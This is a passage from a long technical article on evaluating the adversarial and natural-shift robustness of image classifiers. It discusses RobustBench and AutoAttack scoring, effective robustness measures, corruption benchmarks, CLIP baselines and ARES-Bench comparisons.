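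Later results on RobustBench support them. The next table shows four cases where developers added a new component to an existing adversarially trained network. The Neural ODE block is a layer that solves a differential equation, and MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The figures come from the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

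| Added component | Dataset | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, largest network | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every addition seemed to raise the network's score by one to five points under AutoAttack, but every modified network scored below the original under a tailored attack. For the Neural ODE model, the testers computed adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the modified one. For MeanSparse, they kept the component when running the network but replaced it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. These results remove the evidence that the additions help, but they don't prove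 that the additions do harm, since a harder attack might lower the original networks' scores too.

They also explain why sources disagree about the CIFAR-10 record. *VanillaBench* names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28%, its score under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest score that any accepted attack has produced. By that rule MeanSparse is second with 73.10%, behind the network it was built on, which holds the record with 73.71%. The lower figure for MeanSparse is the better one to quote, because a successful attack shows that the model can be fooled even if an earlier attack failed.

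### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce and colleagues accepted that no automatic attack works on every defence, so they restricted which defences could enter. A model must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must generally not be zero. This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels, for example, since a small change then usually has no effect on the output and the gradient gives an attacker no direction.
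- It must give the same output each time it processes the same image. This excludes defences that add random noise or choose randomly between networks.
- It must not run an optimisation while classifying an image. This excludes defences that first search for a cleaned-up version of the image, because computing gradients through the search is very difficult or expensive.

Developers must also provide a public paper and, except for provisional entries, share the trained model. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves.

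The rules exclude defences that only make attacks harder, but they also exclude some that might work. For instance, they exclude defences that add random noise, which is the basis of a well-known method for proving robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard, and say they would relax the rules if someone developed a reliable standard test for the excluded defences.

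Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. *AUTO-ART*, a review of adversarial testing (Talluri, 2026), describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues in which the reported robustness of this method collapsed. Earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random draws. A leaderboard that tested these defences with its standard attack would probably have ranked them far too high.

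RobustBench has two safeguards for models that meet the rules. AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A random search shouldn't beat attacks with full access to the model, so when it does, the gradients are probably misleading. The idea came from k-winners-take-all, whose score on RobustBench fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. (This was a different network from the ResNet-18 that Tramèr and colleagues attacked.)

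The other safeguard is that anyone can submit a stronger attack. For single adversarially trained networks without unusual components, submitted results have lowered scores by at most 0.13 points on the two CIFAR leaderboards. For example, MALT, an attack from 2024, reduced the top CIFAR-100 score from 42.67% to 42.66%. AutoAttack therefore seems to have stayed reliable for the type of defence that makes up most of the leaderboard, but not for defences with novel components. For most entries, though, the lowest known score is the AutoAttack score, perhaps because nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

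### The corruption leaderboards

RobustBench includes leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur and fog, but recent papers often describe it as purely adversarial. *VanillaBench* lists four tracks as the ones available, all adversarial. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which proposes a new combination of attacks, mentions only leaderboards for perturbations measured by the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. That description was accurate in late 2020, when the RobustBench front page listed only these two types, with others planned. Croce and colleagues added the corruption leaderboards soon afterward, and a later version of their paper counts 26 corruption entries alongside 101 adversarial ones.

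In May 2022, they also added ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that accounts for a scene's three-dimensional layout, so fog can thicken with distance. Croce and colleagues suggested it could reveal whether models had been overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they still sort the leaderboard by ImageNet-C score. A fairer criticism is that RobustBench has no leaderboard of natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' sense, since all its corruptions are edits to existing images.

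The correction that swapped the top two ImageNet-C models came in the same month. ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels square, the size most networks expect. RobustBench's code had enlarged them to 256 pixels and then kept only the central 224, a routine step for ordinary ImageNet photographs. This discarded a border amounting to about 23% of each picture's area:

$$1-\left(\frac{224}{256}\right)^2\approx 0.23$$

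Enlarging an image also blends neighbouring pixels, which probably softened some of the noise that the test was supposed to measure.

### How current the leaderboard is

Croce and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a leaderboard is only useful if it reflects the latest advances, and promised to keep theirs up to date. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In May 2026, the newest announcement on the benchmark's package page was from May 2022.

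RobustBench has been updated more recently than the old announcement suggests. Fourteen of the 98 models, including all of the top ten, date from 2023 or 2024, and the RobustBench code changed in March 2025. But the leaderboard had no CIFAR-10 model from 2025 or 2026, so it reflects research up to about 2024, and someone may have beaten its record since then.

Researchers still rely on AutoAttack and RobustBench. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a different kind of defence, calls AutoAttack the standard tool and RobustBench the reference benchmark.

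### Objections to a fixed attack

Talluri argues that a fixed set of attacks can't give a lasting ranking, because new attacks reverse the order of models. One study he reviews tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and found that worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing. He also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models.

These are two separate problems. An attack that beats AutoAttack under the same norm and budget shows that a published score was too high, though how much this matters depends on the margin. A test with other kinds of change measures robustness more broadly, and a model can fail it even if its AutoAttack score is exactly right. Talluri also overstates the early evidence. He writes that AutoAttack found overestimates above ten points in most cases, but Croce and Hein counted 13 of 49.

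*Adversarial Frontiers* objects to the fixed budget, because a single score can't distinguish a robust model from a failed attack. Testing at a very large budget can help tell them apart. With colour values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can truly do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the developers of one defence had tested it on handwritten digits at this budget without reducing its accuracy to zero, a sign that the attacks weren't working. A curve of accuracy against budget makes such failures easier to spot. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explores an option that takes less computation, using measurements from a light attack to study how comparisons between models change as the budget grows.

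Researchers can also test the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ranks implementations of attacks under equal conditions and can add new ones continuously. RobustBench could use such a ranking to choose a successor to AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues promised in 2020 to switch if another tuning-free attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation, but they would then have to retest well over a hundred models, and scores in older papers would no longer be comparable with the new ones.

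Scores labelled "AutoAttack" still aren't always comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. Its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This doesn't affect comparisons within the paper, since it used the same shortened attack on every model. But the fourth and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are only 0.38 points apart, so an extra half point could change a model's rank if its score were compared with the published ones.

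### Unequal training budgets

RobustBench standardises the attack but not the training. Pan and Yao (2026) object in *FastAT Benchmark* that its entries differ in architecture, training time and use of synthetic images, so a higher score doesn't show that the training method is better.

One method from 2021 appears three times on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list, each time with 100 million synthetic training images. It scores 58.50% with a small ResNet, 63.38% with a mid-sized WideResNet and 66.10% with a large one. The 7.6-point difference between the smallest and largest networks is almost as large as the rise in the CIFAR-10 record from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% in 2024.

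Synthetic data can make an even larger difference. Networks trained with a newer loss function score 57.09% without synthetic images and 67.73% with 20 million of them, although the second network is slightly smaller. The record holder used 300 million, or 6,000 for every real image in CIFAR-10's training set. RobustBench mentions this in a note, but its "extra data" column lists none for the model because that column covers only additional real images. Pan and Yao warn that so much synthetic data may blur the boundary between training and test images.

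For their own benchmark, they trained more than twenty methods on the same small networks for 100 passes, with no additional data. They focused on fast methods, which replace the usual multi-step attack during training with one that takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training scored 44.3% under AutoAttack, or 50.5% with weight averaging. The best fast method scored 50.1% in less than half the training time.

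They also trained every model three times with different random seeds, and the scores of one fast method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points. A leaderboard that tests one trained copy of each model can't reveal this instability, and the developers will have submitted a copy that worked. But as with Tang and colleagues' aligned training recipe, the ranking may not hold under other conditions, such as at the scale of the models that lead RobustBench.

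## Why adversarial accuracy does not predict accuracy under natural shifts

If AutoAttack always found the worst permitted image, it would measure robust accuracy exactly, but only for tiny changes to photographs like those in the training set. Photographing a school bus from behind changes the image much more, and in a different way.

### What each test varies

An adversarial test starts with photographs from the usual distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and looks for the worst point near each one:

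$$A_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \min_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(\hat{x})=y\big]\right]$$

A test of natural shift involves no search. It replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, such as photographs from unusual viewpoints, and counts how many the model $f$ gets right:

$$A_{\text{nat}}=P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

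One score would limit the other only if images from $\mathcal{D}'$ lay within the perturbation budget of images from $\mathcal{D}$, and they almost never do. If an attacker with a budget of 4/255 changes all 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square as far as possible, the straight-line distance from the original is

$$\frac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1$$

Moving a white square, 100 pixels on a side, one pixel to the right on a black background turns one column of 100 pixels black and another white, so 600 colour values change by the full range of 1. The distance is $\sqrt{600}\approx 24.5$, four times as far as the attacker can go, although more than 99% of the values stay the same. In the $p=\infty$ norm, the change is about 64 times the budget. Real photographs have softer edges, but moving one by a pixel still exceeds this budget if even one pair of neighbouring pixels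 differs by more than four steps.

A new viewpoint changes the image far more. If walking round the bus changed half of the colour values by 50 steps each, the distance would be about 54.

Photographs of different things are also far apart compared with the changes an attack is allowed to make. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest distance between images from different categories in several datasets. For Tiny ImageNet (64×64 pixels), it is 0.27 in the $p=\infty$ norm, 17 times an attack budget of 4/255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports separations of three to seven times the usual budgets on four datasets. The regions that attacks search around images from different categories therefore don't overlap, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust to attacks. But those regions also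 leave out nearly all the space between photographs, where a picture from a new viewpoint would fall.

A model could be right everywhere in the regions an adversarial test searches and still be wrong on every new viewpoint. The reverse is also possible. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* points out that a feature that a tiny tailored perturbation can destroy may still survive other changes, such as blur or altered contrast. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts rise together.

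### Moving and rotating images

People can't see a one-pixel shift, but it often affects neural networks. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that moving an image down by one pixel changed a CNN's answer up to 30% of the time. Much larger training sets haven't removed the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a very slight turn of the camera and found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how OpenCLIP and DINOv2, both trained on very large image collections, represented about 40% of test images.

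Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for the most damaging combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to roughly 10% of the image's width. They tried 775 combinations per image because following the gradient, which works well for pixel noise, often missed the worst one. Using the worst combination found for each image cut a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 31%. They also found that models that resist pixel noise don't necessarily resist these rotations and shifts.

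*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien et al., 2022) compares networks trained with TRADES against different attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability. The table gives some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results. The noise comes from projected gradient descent, and the last column is accuracy under the worst shift and rotation found in a grid search.

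| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel noise | Shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% |
| Against pixel noise | 84.9% | 56.6% | 18.5% |
| Against shifts and rotations | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Against both, separately and combined | 83.7% | 54.0% | 76.0% |

Training against pixel noise made the network slightly worse on shifted and rotated images, though part of that drop comes from its lower accuracy on clean images. A leaderboard based on noise would rank it far above the network in the third row, which handles shifts and rotations much better.

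The last row shows that one network can resist both. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that resisting one nearly rules out resisting the other in a simple artificial task, where one pixel is very informative and many others are weakly so. Slight noise on every pixel can outweigh the information in the weak pixels, so a model that resists noise has to rely on the strong one, and a small shift can then hide that pixel among the others. Rowe and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off is much milder for real images.

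All of these tests edit existing images, and most search for the worst edit. To find out whether resistance to attacks helps with new photographs, researchers need to test many models on unaltered ones.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, a comparison about 100 times larger than earlier ones. The models included 78 standard models trained on ImageNet without any special method, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. These published counts add up to 194, not 204. The adversarial attacks used projected gradient descent with small budgets, at most 2/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

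The seven natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests on video frames. Two of the video tests use single frames that people had checked. The other two add up to 20 neighbouring frames to each of these, and a model gets credit only if it classifies every frame in the group correctly.

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted images can be misleading. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while A loses only five. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure by which A would be more robust.

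They first fitted a baseline, $\beta$, that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy $x$, using only the standard models:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x)=w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. Effective robustness is then the accuracy beyond what the baseline predicts:

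$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. If standard models with 80% and 90% clean accuracy usually scored 68% and 81% on the shifted images, A's effective robustness would be +7 points and B's would be −5.

A training method can raise $\rho$ while making a model worse. If it lowers clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little, the model ends up above the baseline but gets fewer images right on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ trained with the method to the same model $f$ without it:

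$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method should make both numbers positive.

### Results on new photographs

Among the standard models, a line fitted to clean accuracy explained nearly all of the variation in accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on those in ObjectNet. Across the other models, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which is accuracy beyond what the line predicted. Accuracy under corruptions had a correlation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in effective robustness.

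Individual models show why. The figures under attack are averages over several attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 21.2% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | about 60% | +0.5 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 47.9% | 47.0% | +1.4 points |
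| ResNeXt-101, pre-trained on Instagram photographs | 82.7% | 30.1% | +1.6 points |
| ResNet-152, trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | 30.6% | +2.1 points |

Adversarial training at 4/255 nearly tripled the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack. Its effective robustness rose by only 1.3 points while its clean accuracy fell by almost 14, so it must classify far fewer ImageNetV2 photographs correctly than before. The gain in effective robustness at 8/255 is also hard to trust because its baseline is an extrapolation. That network's clean accuracy is 47.9%, below the 56.5% of AlexNet, the weakest standard model in the published results.

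The correlations are also low because there was little effective robustness to predict. The published values for ImageNetV2 range from about −1.4 to +2.1 percentage points. The test set has 10,000 photographs, so each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Testing every model on the same photographs reduces the noise in comparisons, but some probably remains and would weaken any correlation. The results are therefore stronger evidence that adversarial training gives no large benefit on ImageNetV2 than that the true correlation is zero.

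Training on larger and more diverse data was the main exception, although its benefits were small and inconsistent. In the best case, it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.2, so quantity alone wasn't enough. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's images, or on 125 of its categories, but neither change affected effective robustness. More images of the same kind raise accuracy on both tests, so raising one more than the other may require different kinds of images. However, these experiments covered only datasets smaller than ImageNet.

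### Where resistance to attacks did help

The results differ sharply for video. The next table gives the correlations between effective robustness under synthetic and natural shifts. (The ImageNetV2 values differ slightly from those above because this analysis also adjusts the synthetic scores for clean accuracy.)

| Natural shift | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
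| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Single frames, ImageNet videos | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single frames, YouTube videos | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst nearby frame, ImageNet videos | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst nearby frame, YouTube videos | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the worst nearby frames of the ImageNet videos and 4.9 points on those of the YouTube videos. This makes sense because the test, like an attack, uses the worst image in a small neighbourhood of similar ones, although the candidates are video frames rather than images generated by an optimiser.

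Higher effective robustness mostly didn't mean more correct answers. For ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the ImageNet videos and −0.7 on the YouTube ones. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between a frame and its worst neighbour, but their accuracy was lower to begin with. The ordinary network is usually better for someone who only wants correct answers, though the smaller loss might matter to someone who needs stable answers from a video camera.

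The best evidence for adversarial training comes from ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A network that combined adversarial training with blocks that smooth its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it classified more renditions correctly than the same network without these methods, although the smoothing blocks may account for part of the gain. An EfficientNet (a family of CNNs) trained with AdvProp, which mixes adversarial examples with clean images during training, scored 57.8%, the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra data.

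Across all the non-standard models, resistance to attacks still correlated at only 0.30 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training can help with a shift even when the adversarial score poorly predicts which models will benefit. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show theoretically in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that adversarial perturbations can lower or raise robustness to a shift, depending on the data.

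### Corruptions as a substitute for natural shifts

A program can corrupt existing photographs with little effort, so a set of corruptions that predicted robustness to natural shifts would save the work of collecting and labelling new ones. Taori and colleagues found that no single corruption did so consistently, though some came closer than others. On ImageNetV2, robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness when they saved the altered images as JPEG files, and 0.34 when they didn't.

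Correlations like these don't show that training on the corruption would help. A ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on images with changed brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2. Another, trained on images with changed colour saturation, lost 1% of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. But on the worst nearby video frames, it lost 18%, and the ordinary network lost 19%.

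Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argue in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of corruptions matters. They consider two corruptions to overlap if training a network on either one makes it more robust to the other. They compared these overlaps to sort 40 corruptions into six groups, most with an obvious theme, such as blurs, lighting changes or image movements. They then drew 1,000 random sets, each with three corruptions from every group, so that no type of change dominated.

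For 21 models, they compared the accuracy lost on each set of corruptions with the accuracy lost on natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

| Natural test set | Balanced sets | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.702 |

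Covering more groups helped even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Sets of six corruptions from two groups averaged 0.668, while sets with one corruption from each of the six groups averaged 0.716.

The balanced sets do better on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, but worse on ImageNetV2 and slightly worse on ObjectNet. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87, so the difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. Using the same models for both does make the comparison somewhat more precise.

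ImageNet-C's correlation with ImageNetV2 is 0.857 in Laugros and colleagues' study, but Taori and colleagues found only 0.24 for corruptions. The two studies used different models, and Laugros and colleagues measured the raw loss of accuracy without adjusting for clean accuracy. Their models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt pre-trained on Instagram photographs, which score 69.8% and 84.2% in Taori and colleagues' results, although Laugros and colleagues describe their models' clean accuracies as comparable. More accurate models usually lose less on every kind of test, and this alone can produce high correlations.

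A balanced set of corruptions can help someone choose among very different models, but it isn't a reliable way to tell whether a training method adds anything beyond clean accuracy.

### A baseline that depends on the training data

Effective robustness compares a model with a baseline, and Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to models trained only on ImageNet. This makes the comparison doubtful for a model such as CLIP, which learned from other images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, and showed that the comparison can even reverse.

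On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on YFCC were mostly above the line for models trained on ImageNet, and so looked more robust. When a test set drawn from YFCC replaced ImageNet, the ImageNet models looked more robust. In each case, the models that looked more robust had training data that didn't match the standard test. They did worse on that test, which lowered the ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted for them.

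Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training set:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

where $x$ and $y$ are now the accuracies on the two tests, and $w_x$ and $w_y$ are their weights. They applied it to CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images. To build the LAION test, they labelled images automatically by matching captions with ImageNet's category names. The table gives the models' average effective robustness, in percentage points, under each baseline.

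| Shifted test set | ImageNet only | ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The second baseline also fitted much better, with the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R rising from 22% to 98%. A flexible formula will fit the models used to build it more closely, so Shi and colleagues also tested the baseline on CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION. For those models, the average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R, so the second test doesn't explain everything.

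CLIP may still be good at handling shifted images, but its accuracy on them is about what its skill on both ordinary test sets would predict. For drawings, this is close to the earlier explanation based on familiar images. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set sampled from it partly measures skill with renditions, and adjusting for that skill removes the advantage it gives.

For photographs, the same reasoning may partly explain why the CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on photographs still did better than expected from its ImageNet score. The model hadn't trained on ImageNet, and some of its advantage may have come from using ImageNet as the only standard test.

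The objection weakens Taori and colleagues' case that diverse data makes models more robust, since the models trained on diverse data had learned partly from images outside ImageNet. It barely affects the near-zero correlation they found for adversarial attacks, because most of the adversarially trained networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the baseline models.

To use two baselines, the tester must know what every model was trained on, but many developers keep their training data private. Shi and colleagues also assume that the two standard tests are closer to each other than to the shifted one.

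Researchers also don't always define effective robustness the same way. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) divides shifted accuracy by clean accuracy. Suppose two models lie on Taori and colleagues' baseline, one with 60% clean and 47% shifted accuracy, the other with 80% and 68%. Both have an effective robustness of zero by the original definition, but their ratios are 0.78 and 0.85. The ratio is therefore higher for the model with higher clean accuracy, an effect the original measure was meant to remove. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rose during training while the original measure fell.

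Clean accuracy isn't the only thing that predicts performance on natural shifts. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a model's outputs for 2,000 pairs of ordinary images from the same category and 2,000 pairs from different categories. Their score is

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared difference, same category}}{\text{average squared difference, different categories}}$$

A high score means the model responds similarly to different pictures of the same thing. Across 27 ImageNet models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.984 with accuracy on ObjectNet and at least 0.905 with accuracy on four other shifts. The correlations were still between 0.66 and 0.95 after adjusting for ImageNet accuracy. The models listed are standard architectures, so the score may not work as well for adversarially trained ones. But the results suggest that a model's responses to ordinary images contain information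 about natural robustness that clean accuracy doesn't capture, and that testers can measure it without an attack.

### Newer image–text models

Studies since 2025 have mostly tested models like CLIP instead of classifiers trained on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training data. Their weaknesses varied with the kind of attack, but their error rates on the renditions in ImageNet-R were all between 6.3% and 9.5%. Models that handle renditions about equally well can therefore differ in how well they resist a particular attack.

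The content of the training data still matters for other changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on a curated collection relied less on backgrounds, and that data quality affected this reliance as much as model size did. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that a larger training set doesn't help by itself.

The most direct recent comparison is *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), which tests 22 models. Some are "robust CLIP" models, versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. These were about as accurate as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images but less accurate on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2%. They also did worse on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a sticker naming something else, averaging 31.6%. SigLIP2, a newer image–text model without adversarial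 fine-tuning, did best in nearly all the tests.

The size of the loss in accuracy is hard to judge because Jia and colleagues report averages for each family of models, and the families may differ in size as well as training. ImageNet-A also exaggerates differences between models that are better than ResNet-50. Still, the result shows more than a near-zero correlation, because the models trained to resist attacks were less accurate than the others on unaltered photographs.

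## Why separate leaderboards cannot show how the two kinds of robustness relate

Jia and colleagues could tell that attack-resistant CLIP models did worse on unaltered photographs because they gave all 22 models the same tests. Robustness scores more often come from separate lists, one for attacks and another for corruptions or new photographs. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, observed that researchers mostly study the two kinds of robustness independently. Liu and colleagues are right that separate lists can't show how the two are related, but running both tests on the same models doesn't always show it either.

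### What two lists of scores leave out

Suppose one leaderboard gives three models robust accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60%, and another gives three models accuracies of 20%, 25% and 30% on photographs from odd viewpoints. The correlation between the two scores depends on the sum

$$\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(n_i-\bar n)$$

where $a_i$ is model $i$'s accuracy under attack, $n_i$ is its accuracy on the shifted photographs, and $\bar a$ and $\bar n$ are the averages. Every term needs both scores for the same model. If the lists covered the same three models but left out their names, there would be six ways to pair the scores. One gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5 and one gives −1. If the lists cover different models, there is no pairing to recover, and longer lists or more precise scores wouldn't help.

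Testing the same models solves that problem but leaves another. Suppose accuracy on shifted images depends on both robust accuracy and clean accuracy, $c_i$:

$$n_i=\alpha+\beta a_i+\gamma c_i+e_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of interest, the change in $n$ that goes with one more point of robust accuracy among models with equal clean accuracy. The last term, $e_i$, covers everything else. Someone who ignores clean accuracy and fits a line to $n$ against $a$ gets a slope of

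$$\beta+\gamma\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in clean accuracy that goes with one more point of robust accuracy in that pool of models. More accurate models usually do better on shifted images, so $\gamma$ is positive. Even if $\beta$ were zero, the line would slope upward in a pool where the more robust models are also more accurate, and downward in a pool where they are less accurate. Differences in architecture and training data can mislead in the same way.

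### The models RobustBench tests twice

RobustBench's attack and corruption leaderboards could in principle supply the missing pairs of scores. Croce and colleagues list 30 downloadable ImageNet models with scores under attack and 12 with scores on corrupted images (the full leaderboards have a few more), but only two models are on both lists.

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 | Corrupted images |
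|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7% | 0.0% | 39.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2, adversarial training | 68.6% | 38.1% | 36.1% |

Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation of −1 here is not evidence of a relationship. The networks also differ in width, not just training. Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy reverses their order, since the ordinary network keeps 51.5% of its clean accuracy and the other keeps 52.6%.

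The CIFAR-10 lists share four models, which show the opposite pattern. The ordinary network scores 73.5% on corrupted images, while the three adversarially trained ones score between 76.8% and 82.8%. But all three are larger than the ordinary network, so their higher scores may have little to do with adversarial training.

The overlap is small because developers submit a model to the leaderboard for the problem they were working on. Most of the ImageNet corruption entries are ResNet-50s with special data augmentation, which nobody built to withstand attacks. Since the models are public, Croce and colleagues could fill in many of the missing scores by running each test on the other list's models, but those scores would still not show how the models perform on new photographs.

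### How ARES-Bench pairs the scores

Of the 55 models in ARES-Bench, 24 were trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, nine were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and three first learned from images without labels. The other 19 were adversarially trained. Liu and colleagues trained 12 of those, all at 4/255, and took the other seven from other groups.

This pool's most useful feature is that 11 architectures appear both with ordinary ImageNet training and with Liu and colleagues' adversarial training. Taori and colleagues had already tested one set of models on both attacks and natural shifts in 2020, but that set predates ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformers.

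The comparisons below use the plain mean over the seven test sets that Liu and colleagues classify as out-of-distribution. The ImageNet-C score is relative to AlexNet, so the mean isn't strictly an accuracy.

### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

Adversarial training raised ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy to 60.1% and lowered its mean over the seven shifts from 37.6 to 30.7. The last column shows how many of the 11 architectures did worse after adversarial training.

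| Test set | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | Change | Architectures that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 27.1 | 17.7 | −9.4 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-V | 22.0 | 12.8 | −9.2 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-A | 41.3 | 14.1 | −27.2 | 10 of 11 |
| ImageNet-C | 55.4 | 40.7 | −14.7 | 10 of 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.1 | 45.1 | +5.0 | 3 of 11 |
| ImageNet-R | 53.5 | 59.4 | +5.9 | 1 of 11 |
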